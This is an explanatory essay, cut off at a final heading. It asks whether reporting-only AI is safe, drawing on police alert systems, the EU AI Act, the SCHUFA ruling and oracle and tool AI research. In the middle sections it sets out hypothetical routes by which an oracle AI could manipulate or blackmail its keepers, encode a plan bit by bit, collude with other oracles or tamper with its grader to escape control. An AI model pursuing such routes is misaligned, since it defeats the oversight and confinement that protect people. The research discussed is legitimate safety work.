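# Does Limiting an AI System to Reporting Limit the Harm It Can Cause?

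## The claim that a system which only reports is low-risk

A reporting-only system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose only output is information, such as an answer, a score, a forecast or an alert. People or other systems take any further action. In October 2025, a gun-detection system of this type at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, sent an alert that flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible gun, and armed police officers handcuffed the student.

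Many proposals for safe AI, and some laws, start from the assumption that a system confined to reporting (also called advisory-only) can do little harm. The assumption comes in three versions, which people often run together:

- A system that cannot act cannot cause serious harm.
- A person between the output and the action will filter out the system's errors.
- A reporting-only system is safer than the same system with permission to act, though it is not safe.

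The three claims require different evidence. A single well-documented case of serious harm would disprove the claim that a system which cannot act cannot cause such harm, provided the system's output contributed to what happened. The claim about filtering depends on how often people catch wrong outputs before acting on them, so one missed error does not disprove it. The comparative claim is the hardest to test because it requires observing the same system, or something close to it, both with and without permission to act. For police alerts, there is no comparable system that makes arrests by itself.

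### Oracles, tools and agents

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They conclude that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. For example, a chemist asks whether a new compound will stay stable at room temperature, and the oracle only returns an answer. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, reserves the term for a superintelligent system, so a present-day chatbot is an oracle only in a loose sense. The entry also distinguishes a predictor, which gives probabilities for future data, from an advisor, which gives answers about what people ought to do. This distinction blurs quickly in police work, where "Possible gun at the east entrance" is a prediction in form, but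 whoever receives it will probably take it as advice to send someone.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the related idea of tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization working on AI risk. His example, repeated in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximize. It works out the possible routes and displays them, and the driver follows one or ignores them all. A tool AI would do the same for harder problems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a similar system, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without goals of its own.

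An agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out to reach a goal. The route planner becomes part of an agent when it is built into a self-driving car. The passenger names a destination, and the car picks the road and drives there. The route calculation may be identical in both cases, but a person no longer has to turn the wheel.

Police alert systems report information, as oracles and tools do, but people use them differently. An oracle answers when asked, and a driver opens a map when it would be useful, but a police alert arrives unrequested. It usually concerns a particular car or person, and it loses its value within minutes because the car is moving. Alerts that are unrequested and urgent leave less room for the unhurried human judgment that the oracle and tool proposals assume.

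### From sensor to officer

A response chain is the set of people, rules and messages that turn an alert into action, such as an arrest. The full chain runs from a sensor to a classifier, then to a human reviewer, a dispatcher and an officer, but real chains often skip a step.

License plate readers, camera systems that read plates and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles (a hot list), show how short the process from observation to report can be. A presentation by Flock Safety, a US company that sells them, describes the steps. Cameras photograph passing vehicles and send the images to the cloud, where software reads the plate and notes features such as make and color. Police then receive instant notifications of matches with national wanted lists, AMBER alerts for abducted children, or custom lists. The company's sample notifications include a stolen vehicle and a suspended student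 entering a campus. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, a match can be based on the vehicle's characteristics as well as its plate.

If glare hides half a license plate, or a microphone picks up a firework, no later step can recover information the sensor didn't record. The classifier sorts the recording into a category, and the vendor or the customer chooses the threshold at which the system sends a message. A lower threshold catches more real guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as bags of chips.

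If the chain includes a human reviewer, that person sees the flagged image or hears the sound clip and can cancel the alert before it reaches the police. An error is easiest to stop at this point because nobody is on the way yet. But the reviewer often works far from the scene, with a few seconds of material and no knowledge of the school or street. A cancellation also has to reach everyone who has already seen the alert. Flock Safety's outline has no reviewer between the software and the police.

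The dispatcher has the alert, perhaps with an image, and can check police databases to see whether a car is still wanted. One dispatch center's manual requires dispatchers to log in to the Flock Safety program and monitor it each shift. A dispatcher can hold an alert back, ask for confirmation, or pass it on with a warning that nobody has confirmed it. The dispatcher's wording matters a lot because it may be all that the officer hears.

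That officer is the last person who can stop the chain, and the only one who sees the car or student in person. The officer can compare the plate on the bumper with the plate in the alert, or watch a person's hands for a moment longer. But a radio call seldom includes how blurred the image was or whether a reviewer hesitated, so the officer often knows the least about the evidence and may believe that waiting is dangerous.

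Police policies try to build checks into the last two steps. They commonly forbid officers to stop a car based on a plate alert alone, and require them to confirm that the plate is still wanted and to compare it by eye with the one in the alert. Flock Safety states in a presentation slide that most plate reader policies require hot list verification before action. Looking at the plate exposes a misread character, while querying the database exposes a hot list that has fallen behind the official record. Neither check catches an error in the official record itself, such as when nobody has entered the recovery of a stolen car.

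### Wrong alerts and how to count them

A false positive is an alert for something that is not there or is no longer true. The bag of chips is an example of the first kind, and the recovered car is an example of the second. With the car, the camera and the software may have worked perfectly, so a test of only how accurately the software reads plates will miss this kind of error.

For the people affected by an alert, the most important measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It can be low even when the software is very good. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a town's cameras in a day, and 20 of them are wanted. The system flags 19 of the 20. It correctly ignores 99.95 percent of the other cars, but wrongly flags about 50. The police therefore receive about 69 alerts, 50 of which point to innocent drivers, and the positive predictive value is 19 divided by 69,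 or about 28 percent.

More generally, let *p* be the share of cars that are wanted, *s* the share of wanted cars that the system catches, and *f* the share of other cars that it wrongly flags. Then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. If 200 of the 100,000 cars were wanted instead of 20, the same software would produce about 190 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of 79 percent. To judge how far to trust an alert, a police department therefore needs to know how rare wanted cars are as well as the vendor's accuracy figure.

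Published figures do not always measure positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. According to the magazine Security Management, Flock Safety states on its website that only nine of every million vehicle alerts sent to police are flagged as inaccurate, a claim the magazine could not independently verify. This would imply a positive predictive value above 99.999 percent, but only if somebody flags every wrong alert. If an officer notices a misread plate and drives on without reporting it, the alert is counted as correct. The figure therefore gives an upper limit on the positive predictive value but does not show how far below that limit the true value is.

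### How vendors and cities use the claim

Vendors present alerts as investigative leads, and their customers use similar language. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* describes safeguards meant to keep plate readers "a focused investigative tool", including policies on access, use, auditing and retention. This wording suits a detective who searches last week's images for a car seen near a burglary and has days to check a match. It fits less well when an alert reaches a patrol car while the vehicle is still in sight. Calling a match a lead leaves the decision to the police in both cases, but the patrol officer has little time to make it.

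### The exemption in the EU AI Act

European law contains a more careful form of the claim. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches duties such as risk management, human oversight and registration to systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists eight areas, law enforcement among them, in which particular uses fall into that class. Article 6(3), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, then exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

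- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier ones, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

Under recital 53 of the EU AI Act, a system lacks material influence when it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. This exemption is much narrower than one for any system that only gives information, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. However, providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They document their assessment before the system goes on the market, and register the system.

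The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, did not change Article 6(3). The paragraphs it added to Article 6 concern safety components and product testing, and it moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) that the Commission had proposed to end the duty to register for providers who exempt themselves under Article 6(3), but the proposal failed in the negotiations. These providers must still register, with a shorter entry that no longer includes their summary of the grounds for the exemption. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

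The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption strictly. They are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for market supervisors. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, so the Commission does not accept, as a matter of law, that such involvement makes the output harmless. A task also does not count as preparatory if its output is a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case at hand. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can qualify, but software that ranks or scores the material for a decision goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

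Yet most police alert systems don't need the exemption, because the draft places them outside the law enforcement list. The European Commission names plate readers and software that detects weapons or gunshots among the systems that would not generally be high-risk under that heading. It reasons that they look for vehicles, objects or sounds and do not assess people. It adds that later use of plate-reader data can create risks, including surveillance overreach and privacy violations, but does not mention mistaken stops at gunpoint.

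A separate heading covers the dispatch of emergency services, and the distinction the draft makes there is hard to justify on grounds of harm. Software that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening and alerts a call-taker is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that alerts responders to an emergency without relying on a call falls under the heading only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send them. A gunshot detector sold as a source of leads could therefore fall outside the heading, even though its alerts send officers to a location as quickly as a call would.

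### The SCHUFA ruling

Europe's highest court has considered the same question, starting with what people did with the output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to banks and other partners. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data and erase incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It said that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions.

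In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a nearly pure version of the claim that a system which only reports is low-risk. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the processing was automated. On the effects, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent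 or authorization by national law.

The CJEU also declined to treat the score as a mere preparatory act because the applicant could then be left without an explanation. The agency would not owe one, since it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one, since it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Police alerts can leave a similar gap in responsibility when the officer who makes a stop cannot explain the classifier and the vendor that supplied it had no part in the stop.

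The ruling applies where the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, so it might not cover a score that banks consult but often overrule. It applies to police alerts only by analogy, because a separate directive governs data processing by the police in criminal matters and a gunshot detector does not score anyone. The law may also change. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI amendments had passed, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

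Article 6(3) of the AI Act and the SCHUFA ruling both depend on how much an output influences a decision. Under the AI Act, the provider assesses this before the product goes on sale, based on its intended purpose. In SCHUFA, the Court relied on what lenders did when they received a low score. A vendor can know in advance that its software will only send messages, but how strongly dispatchers and officers will rely on them has to be measured in the response chain.

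## Theoretical arguments over AI that only answers questions

Writers on advanced AI asked well before the courts did how strongly a machine's output influences the people who receive it. They considered a system much more intelligent than its users, and most of the argument took place in a few papers and forum exchanges between 2012 and 2020.

### Why an oracle looks safer than an unrestricted AI

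The first argument for an oracle is that its developers can physically confine it. They can keep the computer off the internet, give it no robot arms or bank account, and leave it a single channel for its answers. People can read each answer before anyone acts on it. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. If someone asks for the factors of a very large number, a laptop can quickly check the proposed factors by multiplying them, however obscure the method that produced them.

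Armstrong and colleagues say only that an oracle might be safer, and they criticize the control methods they examine. A simple argument supports the firmer conclusion that an oracle is safer than an unrestricted AI. Every safeguard that works for an unrestricted AI can also be used for an oracle, and confinement adds another. This argument is sound as long as everything else stays equal. It can fail if people build the oracle less carefully, or use it for more important decisions, because they believe the restriction has already made it safe.

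The best-known route to harm is social engineering, in which an oracle talks its way out of confinement. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites the earlier paper for the possible methods, which are manipulation, a pretense of benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world in ways that lead to the system's release. It also mentions informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These games had a determined human on both sides, so controlled experiments on how people treat a machine's wrong advice are a better guide to ordinary use.

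An answer can also be dangerous in itself, because a plan may work as promised but have a harmful side effect that nobody thought to ask about. Dependence makes this more likely, since users who have received many good answers will probably check the next one less carefully, and an institution that has dismissed its own experts may be unable to check it at all. Owners can also misuse an oracle that works perfectly by asking it how to ruin a rival or seize power, and confining the oracle does not prevent this.

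Only social engineering requires a system with its own aim. The other routes to harm need a capable system and people who act on its output, so they also apply, on a smaller scale, to software that is not superintelligent.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Karnofsky objected that discussions of oracles assumed an oracle was a confined agent, with a goal that its keepers had to stop it from pursuing. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he describes a tool as a program without a goal and compares its instructions with an agent's. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent's program then carries out A, while the tool's program summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would also score well.

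The tool's program contains no instruction to maximize P in the world, so Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in its output. The tool can still misread a question and rank a bad option first, but the user can inspect the ranking, ask about consequences, change the settings and run it again. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and hoped such a tool would help researchers design a safe agent.

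Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that scoring the options well might require more data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and can report which further data would help and why. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thus defended the safety of tools but conceded that the tool proposal gives no protection against people who don't follow it.

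### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the same year. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argues that the phrase "show the user a plan" hides most of the difficulty. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that turn the user's request into a scoring function, predict the outcome of every possible action, keep the best one and report it. Yudkowsky finds four parts in this sketch whose workings nobody had specified:

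- a part that understands what the user wants;
- a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to;
- a search that finds good plans without trying every possible one;
- a part that explains the chosen plan to the user.

The search matters because no program can examine every plan. Even a route planner takes shortcuts, so the route it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the stated goal. Explaining a plan is harder still, because a full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. Somebody has to decide what a shorter explanation should achieve, and this choice can go wrong in either direction.

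Yudkowsky takes an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This report would count as a success if the program were scored on accurate predictions, because it came true. Scoring the program on how well things turn out for the patient could instead make a false statement score best. In both cases, the program chooses its words for their effect on a person, so displaying a plan is no longer distinct from acting on the world.

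Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal, using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as a test case. A program would compute AIXI's best policy but only print it, using a fixed printing method that serves no goal. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

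Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, so nobody could use it to learn what a policy would do to the world outside. He added that "What will be its effect?" means "What effects would I care about?" Suppose that a plan frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A report that leaves out the music is useless, but a report of every physical consequence would never end. The program therefore needs to know what people value even if it only describes effects.

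Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already copes with both problems. Nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps' internal calculations, but the map on the screen makes its advice easy to understand. Yudkowsky thought this was too easy an example. He replied that the system that won the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for explaining them, and the two did not discuss the point further.

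They disagree mainly about whether a display can convey a plan that its readers could not have worked out themselves. A display can do this for a driving route, because drivers know what a toll or a delay is. If a plan relies on unfamiliar science, however, users would need the system's help to understand the consequences, and they could not check that help either. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that people already understand well.

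### Bostrom's treatment in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses both proposals in its tenth chapter. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists the problems Bostrom sees with oracles. As the system learns more about the world, its definition of "staying inside the box" may change. An oracle rewarded for correct answers may steer its users toward easy questions. It may also do better by making the world easier to predict. Election results, for example, are easier to forecast in a country with only one party. Even a safe, well-confined oracle could still be misused.

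Tools avoid some of this because they have no long-term reward to protect. Bostrom worries about how they search for plans. A weak program finds only familiar kinds of plans, but a much stronger one may, without any intention to deceive, find a plan that scores very well on the stated measure and is disastrous in some way the measure ignores. Karnofsky would answer that the user can look at the plan and reject it, but that again depends on whether the user can understand it.

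Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds a case in which the user loses something by rejecting the plan. A user asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The AI itself is one of the user's most valuable resources, so the best plan may well be to let it do the work. A user who refuses has to settle for a plan that the AI ranks lower.

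### Whether competition turns tools into agents

Gwern's argument against tool AI centers on this pressure. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If human review takes up a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, speeding up every other step can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can therefore at most double its speed without removing them. As the machine's steps get faster, *h* rises, and so does the gain from removing the people.

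Human review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where players consult computers during the game, people at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so the best agent should at least equal the best tool. It should do better where action helps, because it can decide which data to collect, which part of an image to examine and how long to keep calculating. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size.

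This second part assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also counts choices inside a computation as actions. A program that decides where to look in a photograph can still be a reporting-only system, since its only effect on the outside world is the answer it gives. The argument therefore supports giving a system control over its own calculations, and sometimes over its data collection, but does not show that the system needs permission to send money or dispatch a patrol car.

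Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, used the economic argument to defend oracles. He assumed that researchers had already worked out how to make a safe oracle. He argued that whatever safe design people settle on, somebody will be tempted by a more powerful and less safe one, so society has to agree on a limit somewhere. He argued that setting the limit at oracles has two advantages. A rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen is easier to check than a rule about how much impact an agent may have. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to delete the safeguards from an existing agent.

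Commenters replied that a person can formally remain in the loop but have little influence on what happens. They also expected a company profiting from increasingly capable systems to insist that its next upgrade was still narrow AI and therefore exempt from the rule. Byrnes granted that his argument fails if no such agreement can hold. In 2022 he added a note that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

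As of late 2026, the leading AI companies sell models that write and run code, operate other software and work through long tasks without asking permission at each step. They do so because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is good evidence for the economic half of Gwern's argument, which was published long before such products existed. It also counts against Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would take the form of a tool by default.

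The spread of AI agents is weak evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent. A company's chat assistant and its agent often run on the same underlying model, which learned a great deal from predicting a fixed collection of text. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare a model trained to act with a model of the same size and cost trained only to predict. Tools such as spreadsheets and route planners also remain popular, and police alert systems still only report. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents. The spread of agents also doesn't directly show whether a tool is safer, since a restriction can be expensive to keep and still reduce harm.

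### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke focus on the oracle's reward. They assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then choose that output every time. Shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate the reader, but also any incentive to answer correctly.

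Their counterfactual oracle gets around this by learning only from answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that will be measurable later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces a number *o*, which stays hidden for the moment.
3. A random draw decides whether people will ever see *o*. With some small probability they will not, which the paper calls an erasure event, *E*.
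4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of *F*, compares it with *o* and gives the oracle a reward.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. Since the reward is always zero without an erasure, the best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

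In an example using numbers from the paper's experiment, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. If people hear one, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of the forecast. An ordinary oracle is rewarded for how accurate its answer turns out to be after people have read it, so its best forecast solves *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives 10.5. The company then makes 10.5, and the oracle gets a perfect score for a result it partly caused. Researchers call a forecast that changes its own outcome a performative prediction.

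If a counterfactual oracle's answers are erased in one case out of 100, the answer 6 has an expected reward of 0, the maximum, and the answer 10.5 has one of 0.01 × −(6 − 10.5)², or about −0.2. The system also gains nothing from a message that persuades people to release it, because any episode in which they read the message has already ended with a reward of zero.

This safety measure makes the forecasts inaccurate in the other 99 cases, because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. People read a forecast of 6, react to it, and the company makes 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies whose undisturbed profits ran from 25 down to 0. Its error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others. Under the experiment's rule, even with a perfectly trained oracle, each profit would end up 30 percent higher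 than the published forecast.

The design also limits what people can ask. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, doctors try the treatment and record the result. The design also rules out putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then account for people reading the second one's, and the forecast would again depend on its readers. A commenter on Armstrong's *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too, so that people could ask again. Armstrong replied that the answers would then describe a very strange world. With an erasure rate of one in 100, five erasures in a row happen once in ten billion tries, and users frustrated by them might behave unlike anyone in the real world.

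Armstrong offered prizes in *Contest* (2019) for good questions to ask an oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) reports that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would have achieved if they had done a piece of difficult work themselves. If the oracle's answer is erased, people do the work, and otherwise they read the prediction and save the time.

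One entry went further by having a machine carry out whatever action the oracle predicted a committee would recommend. This turns an oracle into an agent without changing the oracle. The entry's author thought the only difference from another submission, in which a person reads the advice and follows it, was the human in the loop.

### Objections to the counterfactual design

Early in training, an oracle tries out answers more or less at random. One critic in the forum thread *Problems with counterfactual oracles* feared that, because people read almost everything the oracle produces, it might by chance write a message that persuades them to release it. Another participant replied that the reward does not favor such messages and that the oracle is very unlikely to write one at random.

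The critic then worried that the oracle would learn too slowly. If erasures happen once in a million questions, a thousand training examples require a billion questions, and the oracle gives poor answers all that time. Participants suggested training it on past data first and ignoring the unrewarded episodes. The critic agreed that this could work but thought it left little that was new. The reply was that the random draw is still useful because it comes after the oracle has answered, so the training cases are a fair sample of the questions people really ask, whereas a fixed set of past data goes out of date.

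Another objection is that if a very intelligent oracle could tamper with the automatic grader, for example through the text of an answer, tampering would earn it the highest reward. People could not catch this by reading the answers, because the design does not allow them to. Defenders proposed a grader so simple that it has nothing to attack. It records the true value before it receives the answer, then measures the distance between them. This is convincing when the answer is a number, but a grader that judges whether a predicted essay resembles a real one would probably have to be an AI model too, and such models have their own weaknesses.

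### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. The operators list outputs they are confident are safe, and the oracle has to pick one. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

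Suppose that the list names five stocks and the question is which will do best over the next week. The operators read the answer, wait a week and rank the five stocks. If *r* is the rank of the stock that the oracle chose, its reward is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of items on the list. Choosing the best stock earns 1, the second best 0.75, and the worst 0.

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers. The low-bandwidth oracle still has that incentive but lacks the means, because it must choose its answers from a list that does not include the message that would get it released.

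An oracle's answers can still be self-fulfilling. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a stock, they may buy it and push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer does not change when the answer is published. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle's answer then determines the outcome.

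Some useful questions have no answer that anyone can look up later. For example, a funder may want to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. *Contest* suggests funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle if, a year later, the funder judges that its choice did better. With a million projects on the list, each answer still carries about 20 bits of information, and somebody has to be confident that every project is safe to fund.

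Splitting a long answer between several oracles can bring back the danger. Suppose that operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the full answer may be dangerous even if each half is harmless. The oracles cannot cooperate if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if the operators can judge only the complete answer, both oracles stand to gain from helping to write a message that gets them released.

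### Reward that ends with the question

Both designs assume that the reward is episodic, meaning that nothing after the current question ends can affect it. Without this assumption, a low-bandwidth oracle could spread a harmful message over many answers. A counterfactual oracle could give the same manipulative answer every time, score poorly in the rare erased episodes, and collect its reward once people had released it.

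A commenter on *Oracle paper* made that second point and asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward, so they can define it to end with the episode and train the oracle on it. But choosing the reward doesn't determine what the trained system will pursue, since a system can learn a goal that merely coincided with high reward during training. One entrant in the contest admitted that his design came with no guarantee on this point. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by being a predictor without goals.

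Even a strictly episodic reward may not be enough when several oracles exist. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a hypothetical case in which one oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields. Each ignores the influence of its own answer but not that of the other's. Both could then issue numbers that encode the same hostile AI, which, once built, would manipulate stock prices and harvests to match those numbers. Each oracle's forecast would be correct even if no one read it, because the other oracle's answer would be enough to get the AI built.

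Commenters on *Contest* described a related danger that arises with only one oracle. People ask the oracle to predict a useful message to their past selves, which they promise to write a week later if the oracle's answer is erased unread. If a hostile AI has taken control by then, it will write the message instead, and the oracle's prediction will deliver it to people in the present. A chain of such predictions could carry a message back over decades. One proposed remedy was to break the chain by not using week-long oracles for a week after every erasure. The low-bandwidth oracle has a milder version of the problem, because it might recommend whichever option lets a hostile AI survive and reward the oracle.

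These scenarios require extraordinary predictive power and an AI that would accept a loss in its own world to gain control of one it will never see. They are of little use for judging present systems, but they show that testing one reporting-only system in isolation can miss harms that arise when several such systems influence the same events.

### Whether a yes or a no can be dangerous

One argument from the forums is that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could lead people into disaster. Any plan or computer program can be written as a string of ones and zeros. The oracle could answer honestly until its users trusted it completely, then give answers that spell out, bit by bit, a plan that serves its own goal. People would carry out the plan without seeing where it leads.

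An oracle limited to short answers could still convey a long program over many questions, though ordinary users would not ask "Is the first bit a 1?" thousands of times in a row. Even 20 yes-or-no answers can select among about a million possibilities, but users write the questions and can decide them in advance. They can also reset the oracle after each answer, so that it has no plan to continue, and episodic reward serves the same purpose. Limiting the length of each answer offers less protection when the user has bad intentions. Someone who wants a program for an attack can request it one bit at a time, and the limit only makes this slower.

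Neither design does much about a more ordinary danger, a single wrong answer. No item on the low-bandwidth oracle's list will persuade people to release it, but whether an item is safe to act on depends on the question and on what the reader does next. The answer "yes" is harmless if the question is whether a number is prime, but may be fatal if the question is whether a wire is dead. A gun detector that can only send an alert or stay silent has about the lowest bandwidth possible, yet one wrong alert from such a system brought armed officers to a student with a bag of chips.

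## Predictors without goals, and predictions that change the outcome

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracle designs assume an AI that would manipulate its readers if this earned it a higher reward. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a plan for training a predictor that has no such motive. If the plan worked, it would remove the danger of an oracle with its own aims. But the predictor's output can still change what people do, and therefore whether a prediction comes true.

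### The design of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning what a system can do in the world. Its proposed design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to giving probabilities, and aims to leave out the goals.

The system has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories of cause and effect that would explain them, giving each theory a probability that is higher if it is short and fits the data well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is across all the theories. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally probable, and one puts the risk of liver damage at 1 percent and the other at 40 percent. The system should answer about 20 percent, whereas a system that used only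 the first theory would answer 1 percent, which might be far too low. There are too many possible theories to add up, so a neural network approximates the sum, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

Ordinary language models learn by imitating text whose authors lie, make mistakes and want things. Scientist AI would treat the same text as evidence to explain. It would take as fact only that someone wrote a sentence, and would consider possible causes, such as the sentence being true or the author wanting to sell something. The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next.

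A theory might fit the data and still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because an agenda makes a theory longer, and each extra bit of length halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times smaller. They add that this threat needs more research.

One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose that an agent plans to delete a set of old files, and its instructions forbid destroying customer data. The guardrail works in three steps:

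1. The world model lists the plausible readings of the rule, such as whether backups count as customer data.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the deletion breaks the rule under at least one of these readings.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

A low threshold will also block harmless actions. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a plan whose harm the guardrail cannot foresee. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model as the guardrail, but they would train the full version from scratch because a model trained to imitate people may have picked up human drives.

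Like an oracle, the predictor can become part of an agent if a user keeps asking it what an agent with some goal would do next, carries out each answer and feeds back the results. The paper argues that preventing this takes laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards.

### LawZero's safety case

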